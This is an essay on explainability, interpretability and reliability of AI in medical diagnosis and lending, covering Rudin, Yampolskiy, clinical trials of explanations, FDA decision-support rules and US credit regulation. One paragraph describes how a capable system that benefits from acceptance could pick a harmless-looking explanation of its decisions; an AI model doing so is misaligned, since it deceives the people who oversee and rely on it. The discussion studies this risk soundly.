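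Results on credit data are more mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3–5 AUC points. A gain of four points from an AUC of 0.75 would mean the model ranks the defaulter as riskier in 79 of 100 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, instead of 75. Logistic regression has still remained the standard in regulated consumer lending. As in the readmission data, a better interpretable model might recover some of the gain.

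The newest black-box models may have widened the accuracy gap between black-box and interpretable models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The best on average were recent tabular foundation models, which are trained on huge numbers of other tables, many of them artificial, and can then make predictions from a lender's records without further training. Their advantage was largest on small datasets and on those with few defaults, so a lender with a new product may lose more accuracy by insisting on a simple model. The paper also cites several studies in which interpretable methods, including additive models, lost little accuracy.

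Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on complicated combinations of features, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. For example, a long loan might raise the risk for some combinations of age, job and savings and lower it for others. A model that adds up the effects of single features and pairs can't fully represent this.

A lender can't easily tell in advance which interpretable method will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably indicate which would do best. A poor result from one simple model is therefore weak evidence that a black box is necessary. Rudin suggests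 requiring any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would at least force it to try them.

### Images

Simple models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel has no natural meaning. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in accuracy for images, and proposes a partly interpretable kind called a prototype network. During training, it selects patches of the images as typical examples of each class. To classify a photograph of a bird, it compares parts of the photograph with patches such as the head or throat of a sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons determine the output, so they are not an approximation added afterwards.

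Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which researchers had built them. This is much weaker evidence than the comparisons on tabular data, because a small difference in accuracy that may not matter when recognizing birds could harm patients when detecting pneumonia.

A prototype network still uses a neural network to calculate the similarities. A radiologist could see that it had matched a cloudy patch with one from an earlier case of pneumonia, but not which property of the two patches made them similar. She would notice if the matching patch were a side marker, however, so the method could expose some shortcuts.

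Another approach is to turn the image into a table of findings first. Seven of the 46 features in the pneumonia data were findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. People can easily follow how the additive model uses these findings, but somebody has to read the X-ray first. If a neural network reads it, the hardest step is still a black box. Rudin's case is therefore much stronger for loan applications than for scans.

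### Can an explanation be both accurate and easy to follow?

When a lender or hospital does use a black box, people may want an explanation that is both faithful and comprehensible. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is impossible for some decisions of advanced AI. A complete account of a neural network's decision would have to include every weight that contributed to it. Such an account is a copy of the network, so nobody can read it. A shorter account leaves out some of what contributed, so it is less accurate. He concludes that a "non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable".

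He illustrates this with a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using 100 features of the applicant. A list of all the features and their weights would not help her much. The lender may instead name the one or two most important features. But the other 98 also contributed, and the network might have decided differently using only the top two.

Rudin similarly argues that if an explanation matched a black box on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. She therefore wants models that need no separate explanation, whereas Yampolskiy expects advanced systems to remain unexplainable.

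To put numbers on Yampolskiy's loan example, suppose a lender adds up the contributions of 100 features and refuses anyone whose total is below 0. Two applicants have the same two worst features but differ in the other 98.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Worst feature | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Second-worst feature | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Other 98 features together | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.3 | −1.3 |
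| Total without the worst feature's effect | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Total without the second-worst feature's effect | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total without either effect | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The lender could send both applicants a letter naming the same two reasons. The letter would correctly list what counted most against each applicant, but not what would change the decision. The first applicant would get the loan if she removed either problem, while the second would have to remove both. The two reasons don't guarantee a refusal either. A third applicant with the same two problems and +2.0 from her other features would have a total of +0.2 and get the loan.

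Yampolskiy is therefore right that the short letter omits something important. But the lender could add it in one sentence, such as "Removing either problem would be enough" or "You would need to remove both." Neither applicant needs a list of the other 98 contributions to decide what to do. In a real neural network the contributions would not simply add up, but the lender could still run the network on the altered application and report the exact result.

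An auditor who wants to recalculate the total does need all 100 contributions, so whether an explanation is complete depends on the question being asked. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledge that the original argument doesn't specify what accuracy is measured against. Their survey lists Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims, one about explaining and one about understanding, as unproven.

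### The counting argument

Yampolskiy also gives a mathematical argument, which treats an explanation as a compressed version of the model and its data, stored as a string of zeros and ones. There are eight strings of three digits but only seven shorter ones (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string). If every three-digit string had a shorter code, two would have to share one, and nobody could tell from the code which was meant. In general, there are 2ⁿ strings of length *n* and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten them all without losing information.

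Most strings are nearly impossible to compress, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. But this applies to strings picked at random, which a trained model is not. If a model predicts well on new cases, it has probably learned regularities, and regularities make compression possible. For example, a network with a million weights might approve exactly those applicants who earn more than 40,000 dollars. One sentence would then fully describe its behavior, even though listing its weights would take many pages.

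In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) avoids this problem by measuring a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Any explanation simpler than that must disagree with the model on some input, because otherwise it would be a shorter program for the same model. This limits explanations of a whole model, but Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold near one input. For example, if an applicant scores 515 and each 1,000 dollars of income changes the score by one point, "about 515 points" is accurate to within two points for any income within 2,000 dollars of the applicant's.

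An explanation of one decision can be short and exact even when the model is huge. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of late accounts. Printing the whole model would take pages, but an applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one, because it guarantees refusal whatever else is in her record. This is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's general conclusion. An approval would be harder to explain in full, because the lender would have to show that none of the conditions applied, but few people ask why they were approved.

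Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more precise result. Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model gives to the right output *y* for an input *x*. Let |*e*| be the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to *x*, and *L* the most digits that a computer needs to store one character. Leaving out a constant and a smaller term, they show that

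−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*),

where *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The first term is small when the model performs well. If the right output is complicated, the explanation must then be long.

The result matters for systems that write long texts or generate images, but hardly matters for the loan scorer. A program can produce "approve", "refuse" or a one-word diagnosis with a very short instruction, so *C* is tiny and the inequality sets no useful minimum length. For complicated outputs, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts that matter for the application.

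Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true mathematical statements have no proof in a given formal system. He compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But a system reaches any decision through a finite calculation, and a full record of that calculation explains how. Gödel's theorem could at most prevent a proof that the decision was right. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the full record, or something equivalent to it, as the only perfectly correct explanation.

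### Systems far more capable than their readers

Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with systems far more intelligent than any person, and accepts that simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe player, are easy to explain. Part of his argument still holds for highly capable systems, because even a narrow question may have a long answer.

He gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and justifies the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A complete proof has to cover every possible reply. If the opponent had only three replies each time, there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 sequences to check. A computer could check them all, but a person could not realistically read them, and there may be no shorter proof.

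But the first complete answer may not be the shortest. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from 17 million lines to about 76,000 in five days. Nobody knows how much shorter it could become, and no general method can find the shortest version.

Yampolskiy also suggests that an idea requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever scored that high. This part of his argument is weaker, because people don't have to understand an idea alone or all at once. They can use notes and computers and divide the work among specialists, as mathematicians do with long proofs.

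A more serious problem is that readers who can't follow the full calculation have to rely on whoever simplifies it. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that several simplified explanations may fit the same decision, some making it look harmless and others exposing a fault. A system that benefits from having its decisions accepted could choose an explanation that makes the decision look harmless, and understanding its readers better would help it do so. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, but the danger doesn't depend on a complete one. Readers can partly protect themselves by asking for claims they can test, such as what the system would do if a certain input changed.

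Yampolskiy considers systems that make only decisions they can explain, but objects that these won't always be the best decisions. Performance and comprehensibility would then conflict, to a degree that depends on the task. OpenAI's training for checkable answers reduced performance in grade-school mathematics, though later researchers avoided this loss.

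## What does medical diagnosis need?

The people affected by a diagnosis from the chest-scan reader need different things from it. The patient needs it to be right, so reliability matters most to her. The hospital that buys the reader and the regulator that approves it for sale need verifiability, because they shouldn't have to take the company's word for the reader's error rate. The radiologist has to decide whether to act on the 83% on her screen, and the usual argument for explainability is that knowing the true reasons for that figure would help her decide. The patient then has to agree to treatment, which she can do properly only if the information she gets is comprehensible to her.

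Few people dispute that diagnosis needs reliability and some independent check on it, but people disagree about whether it also needs explanations. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against requiring explanations from clinical AI and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One camp follows the bioethicist Alex John London, who puts accuracy above explainability. The other follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice).

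### The case that reliability is enough

London (2019) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that to justify a recommendation, an expert would have to show how it follows from a causal model of the field and from accepted principles for acting on that model. Medicine often has no such model, because doctors don't know what causes many diseases or why many treatments work. Blackman and Veerapen quote other writers on London's side, who mention acetaminophen (paracetamol), the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery. Doctors use all three because they work, although nobody fully understands how. London adds that rigorous testing is often a better guide than the theories meant to explain its results.

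London concludes that where causal knowledge is lacking, putting explainability ahead of accuracy would harm patients through missed diseases and unnecessary tests. If a black box detects 920 of 1,000 pneumonias and an interpretable model detects 890, a hospital that chooses the interpretable model misses 30 more patients. The explanations would have to prevent at least as much harm elsewhere to make up for that. The argument applies only where there is such a gap in accuracy. The gap is often close to zero on tables of patient data, so the argument is strongest for scans.

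Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when doctors may trust a system they can't understand. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how eyes work. Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies this view to algorithms. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right if a reliable dosing system recommended it.

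Reliability here depends on formal methods, expert knowledge and the research practices behind the system, as well as test scores. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on test data but would still be unreliable, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

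In that example, experts can reject the system on the basis of its inputs alone. The COVID-19 models that relied on side markers had a suitable input, a chest X-ray, so experts could object only after researchers discovered what the models were using. Computational reliabilism may therefore itself require some knowledge of what drives a model's outputs. Engineers and auditors could obtain that knowledge once, by experiment, without anyone explaining each diagnosis to a radiologist.

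Durán and Jongsma also limit their claim to what a doctor may believe, which they accept isn't enough to justify what she does. In *Response to our reviewers*, they discuss the worry that computational reliabilism is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

### Is a good average enough for one patient?

Critics of the comparison with drugs point out that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to other hospitals, while an AI system can do worse at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen quote a case from Thailand. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but it couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital there because of poor lighting. This is a good reason not to rely on somebody else's test results, but it doesn't count against reliability as the standard, because the hospital could have found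 the problem by testing the model on its own patients.

Another critic in their review says the comparison overlooks what doctors do know. A doctor may not know how lithium works in the brain, but she knows why she is prescribing it to this patient. She also knows who took part in the trials, and might decide against lithium for someone whose age or ethnicity was rare among the participants. With a black box, she doesn't know which features affected its output, so it is harder to judge whether something unusual about her patient matters.

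Someone who thinks reliability is enough can answer part of this with better statistics. Suppose the chest-scan reader is right on 864 of 900 scans of patients who could stand, and on 70 of 100 scans of patients too ill to leave their beds. Its overall accuracy is 93.4%, but a radiologist with a bedridden patient should use the 70% figure. For that she needs separate results for bedridden patients, not an explanation. But separate results exist only for groups that somebody thought to test, so there may be no figure for a patient with one lung.

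Buijsman's main objection is that the system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions that reach patients, because a person usually makes those decisions and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort.

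Wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The experiment shows how strongly wrong suggestions can influence radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this does harm, because a 30% error rate is far higher than a hospital should accept.

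Buijsman thinks good explanations would reduce this problem by making the advice easier to check. He concedes that common explanation methods have shown little benefit in experiments, but points out that participants also remained poor at predicting what the AI would do. So the explanations may have failed to produce understanding, in which case the experiments don't show that understanding is useless. This reading is fair, but gives hospitals no reason to buy the explanation tools that exist now.

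Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, his argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. Breast screening may be such a case. The good results of the Swedish MASAI trial came from radiologists and AI working together, so they already reflect the effects of any tendency among radiologists to ignore the AI or follow it blindly. This kind of evidence largely answers his objection, unlike a model's accuracy on stored scans.

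### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis?

After a serious error, somebody has to find out why it happened and prevent a repeat. Buijsman argues that this is harder when a doctor relied on an AI and nobody knows why the AI was wrong. Sometimes people can work out the cause from the pattern of errors. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could easily guess the cause from the moon's shape and color. Subtler errors may be harder to trace.

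The doctor also has to justify her decision to the patient, colleagues and perhaps a court. Some writers conclude that relying on advice without knowing the reasons for it is negligent. Blackman and Veerapen disagree, and compare unexplained AI tools with clinical practice guidelines. A doctor who follows a guideline rarely checks every trial behind it, and few people would call that negligent. But unlike a black box, which gives only its result, a guideline states its rule openly, for example that it applies to adults with a certain blood pressure, so the doctor can see whether it fits her patient.

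Blackman and Veerapen also object that many arguments for explainability rest on the assumption that using an AI means relying on it alone. A radiologist who reads the scan herself, considers the patient's fever and counts the AI's 83% as one more piece of evidence can give reasons for her diagnosis, even if she can't explain how the AI arrived at that number. They find the case compelling against black boxes that act without a doctor, but don't think it extends to every tool that can't be explained.

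Buijsman reaches a similar position, although he argues for explanations. He thinks somebody must be able to explain the final decision, so hospitals should avoid systems that produce something close to that decision and leave a person to check it. They can use opaque AI in other roles. For example, an AI that only moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue leaves the radiologist to form and defend her own diagnosis.

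Some decisions can still go unexplained when the AI has only a supporting role, though. If the AI in the Swedish trial assigned a mammogram to a single radiologist and she missed a cancer, she could explain what she saw, but perhaps nobody could explain why the AI hadn't assigned a second one.

### False reassurance

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods can't do what people want them to do for a single patient. Their main example is a heat map, a kind of saliency map, laid over a chest X-ray that a model has classified as pneumonia. The map shows which areas most influenced the classification, but not which features in those areas mattered. The bright area might contain a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart and a blood vessel. A radiologist who sees the patch will tend to assume that it influenced the classification and feel reassured, although the model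 may have used something else.

They would protect patients through thorough validation, including external validation. They still think explanations are useful to developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases. The researchers who found that the COVID-19 models relied on side markers used saliency maps in this way.

Other papers describe related dangers. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for cases where a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. For instance, if an explanation lists asthma as a reason for a low predicted risk of death, a doctor might conclude that asthma protects people.

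*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can still give users a working understanding of a black box, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This matters because an accurate system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. But this argument depends on doctors' attitudes, which a good trial might change. Trials can also test whether explanations make clinicians more accurate.

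### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early trial. In 13 US states, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and viewed their chest X-rays. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three of them from a systematically biased model. About half, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the image.

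The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed evidence of the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The problem therefore went beyond the one Ghassemi and colleagues describe, because the explanations did little to protect clinicians even when the highlighted area was plainly the wrong one.

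Several later trials have used different kinds of explanation. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a saliency map. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compared 76 dermatologists' accuracy when they saw only an AI's predictions with their accuracy when they also saw explanations.

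In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, which combine a short description with a CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output as a plain answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes.

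The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trial | Kind of explanation | Change from the AI's answer alone | Further change with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, normal model | Image-based | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Image-based | −11.3 | +2.3 |
| Neurosurgeons | Saliency map | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Dermatologists | Modeled on a dermatologist's reasons | – | +2.8 |
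| Spitzer and colleagues | List of five diagnoses | +5.0 | −2.5 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 | +7.2 |

The neurosurgeons' extra gain could be due to chance, though the dermatologists' probably wasn't. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The gain of 7.2 points from step-by-step reasoning is the best result for explanations, but part of it may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and on 15 when it gave a plain answer. A radiologist who copied every answer would have gained five points from the change of format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the three formats were all right or all wrong, though they point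 out that this excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted it 30% of the time. Those who saw the list adopted its first diagnosis 63–80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. Those who saw a plain answer adopted the wrong diagnosis 25–31% of the time, so the reasoning made radiologists no better at rejecting errors than no explanation. It may have made them more willing to accept correct answers, which they adopted 91–94% of the time with the reasoning and 81–90% with the plain answer.

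GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists, so none of the formats produced complementary performance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, with a similar result. Half of the 50 physicians had access to a language model, and they scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Newer models are better than GPT-4, so doctors who often overrule them may lose more accuracy. These results are a problem for both sides of the debate. Explanations apparently don't yet let doctors use everything a good model has to offer, but if only reliability matters, it is unclear why a doctor should have the last word.

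Exam-like cases can't settle that question, because they leave out most of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask and examining the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomized evidence on language models comes from written cases or structured tasks. There is even less research on explanations in everyday care. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, found that 15 of 20 studies never mentioned explainability, and none tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

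### What the patient has to understand

Consent is a reason to require explanations even when a system is accurate. Buijsman compares the case for reliability to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, in which a trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom he cites, reply that defendants must also have a chance to speak and present evidence, even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing them. Chan similarly claims that respecting patients' dignity and autonomy requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.

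It is less clear what the explanation has to cover. In Blackman and Veerapen's review, some authors hold that a patient must understand how the AI works, and others that she must understand the possible benefits and harms. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained AI outputs with idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and with diagnoses by exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out alternatives. Patients consent to treatment in both situations, although nobody can tell them exactly why they are ill. The comparison is limited, because a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can at least say what she ruled out and how.

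A patient with suspected pneumonia needs to know how likely she is to have it, what the treatment might do to her and what could happen if she waits. She may also want to know that software contributed to the diagnosis. Telling her this requires a calibrated probability and language she understands, but not an account of the neural network. The tests of simplified letters and reports suggest that hospitals can write in language patients understand.

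Reasons still matter to the patient, because she may have information that the chest-scan reader lacks. If the radiologist mentions a worrying cloudy patch in the lower left lung, the patient might answer that an old operation left a scar there. She can offer that correction only if somebody tells her what the diagnosis is based on. A radiologist who has examined the scan can tell her this without knowing what the 83% was based on, but one who has only the number can't.

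### The FDA's condition

US law attaches a consequence to whether a clinician can check a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
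2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single laboratory results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may meet the fourth criterion in ways other than those it recommends.

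The chest-scan reader analyzes an image, so it fails the first criterion and remains a device, however good its explanations are. For software that meets the first three criteria, the FDA (2026) recommends that the developer tell the clinician in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it was built and tested, and what the tests found. The clinician should also be able to see whether the test data resemble her own patients. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing laboratory result.

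Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also notes that people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when a decision is urgent. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, even if it uses only ordinary medical records.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the written report and the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and tells users how well it performs. It still fails because clinicians don't know which information it takes from the record, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, how varied they were, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. In another example, a program ranks treatments for depression according to published studies.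 It fails because it doesn't provide the full studies or show which of them best match the patient.

The fourth criterion mainly tests verifiability, specifically whether a clinician can check a single recommendation. It also requires some comprehensibility, since the intended user has to understand the information. The FDA says some developers may need to test this with users. The mammogram example also requires explainability, because clinicians must learn which variables were influential. But the guidance describes no test of whether the variables a program names drove its output, so an unfaithful explanation could go unnoticed.

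For reliability, developers should report their study results, but the criterion sets no minimum accuracy. When software meets all four criteria, the clinician takes over a check that the regulator would otherwise perform, which works only if she carries it out. On review, the law requires only that the developer intend the software to enable one, whether or not clinicians carry it out. The evidence that doctors accept wrong answers with persuasive citations is a reason for caution.

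Software that still counts as a medical device faces different expectations. According to the trade magazine 24x7, draft FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices covers their design, development, maintenance and documentation, and the agency sought comments on transparency and bias.

Regulation of generative AI, including language models, is still unsettled. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. According to the law firm Katten, the FDA would demand more of devices that have more serious clinical roles and act more independently. Developers might also have to put devices through a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on physicians' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. That would make reliability the main test,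 much as London would want. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the groups consider developers best equipped to evaluate them. It is reasonable to hold developers responsible for a device's general error rate, which a single doctor cannot measure, but less reasonable to hold them responsible for the decision to follow the device's advice for a patient they have never seen.

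## What do credit decisions need?

A lender and a loan applicant can want different things even when the lender's model works as intended, whereas a doctor and a patient usually both want a correct diagnosis. Suppose a lender earns 100 dollars on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 400 dollars on one that defaults. It breaks even when four in five borrowers repay, so it refuses anyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%. If 100 applicants each have a 75% chance, lending to them all would earn about 7,500 dollars and lose about 10,000. The lender refuses them all, although about 75 of them would have repaid.

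A refused applicant may want to correct a false entry in her record, contest the decision by showing that it was wrong and having it reversed, or accept it and seek recourse, meaning steps she can take to get a different decision later. Each aim requires different information. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* that lenders have little incentive to hand over evidence that applicants could use against them.

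Applicants also benefit from reliability. FinRegLab (2026) lists fewer mistaken refusals among the advantages of machine learning in lending. But it is harder to argue here than in medicine that proven reliability is enough. Because of selective labels, a lender can't count its wrongful refusals. It depends partly on applicants to point them out, which applicants can do only if they know what the decision was based on.

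### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US law from 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the passing score or meet its internal standards.

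Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be factors it actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short.

The applicant who earns 10,000 dollars and has missed two payments scored 450 points when she needed 520. A letter that listed "income" and "missed payments" would probably meet the lender's duty to give reasons. She wouldn't learn from it her score, the pass mark, or that she would have been refused even if she had paid on time. The duty is therefore mainly one of explainability, because it requires true reasons but not enough detail for her to plan what to do next.

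The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, applied the duty to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if that reason doesn't reflect the real one. The bureau can withdraw these circulars, which only give its reading of the law, but the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation. In August, Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that ECOA already requires specific and accurate reasons. It wrote that regulators should reject the claim that a complex model excuses a lender from giving them.

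A lender with a black-box model can try to comply with Regulation B by running an explanation tool and copying the top four features into a letter. The regulation doesn't prescribe a test of whether the tool is faithful to the model, and in FinRegLab's earlier evaluation some tools did little better than choosing features at random.

Reasons are also a poor way to detect discrimination, the Act's main concern. Better Markets argues that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking data that stands in for a protected attribute. A postcode, for example, can stand in for race. An applicant who reads "postcode" in her letter can't see how the model treats other people. To detect discrimination, somebody has to compare the results for whole groups, which is called disparate-impact analysis. This requires access to the lender's records, so verifiability matters more here than the reasons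 in any letter.

Congress could also weaken the duty. In September 2026, nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders about a section of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (Common Cause and others, 2026). They say the section would let financial firms obtain sweeping exemptions from the law for AI test projects, and they fear this would erode protections, including ECOA's.

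### What bank examiners look at

Bank regulators also supervise the models, mainly to protect the banks. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how banks should develop, validate and oversee models. An opinion piece in American Banker describes the guidance as the governance standard for the next 15 years.

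On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026), another opinion piece, objects that the new version leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The agencies promised to ask for information on how to govern these systems, but gave no date. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, saying it makes room for innovation. The critic in American Banker agrees that the old guidance suited language models poorly, but objects to removing it without a replacement.

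The gap is narrower than "bereft of AI guidance" suggests. OCC (2026), a later framework for examiners, states that the new guidance still applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The guidance therefore covers an ordinary loan scorer, including a neural network that turns a few dozen features into a probability, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision.

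The OCC announced that framework on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the current administration's name for AI. The framework explicitly covers credit decisions and has 16 components, including testing, compliance, and documentation and auditability. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of its use, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. Under that approach, a simple program that can refuse loans by itself may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced one that drafts internal memos.

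According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Later that month, Better Markets criticized the OCC's AI guidance for not addressing the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible". The group also says the guidance omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. It wants a guaranteed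 explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

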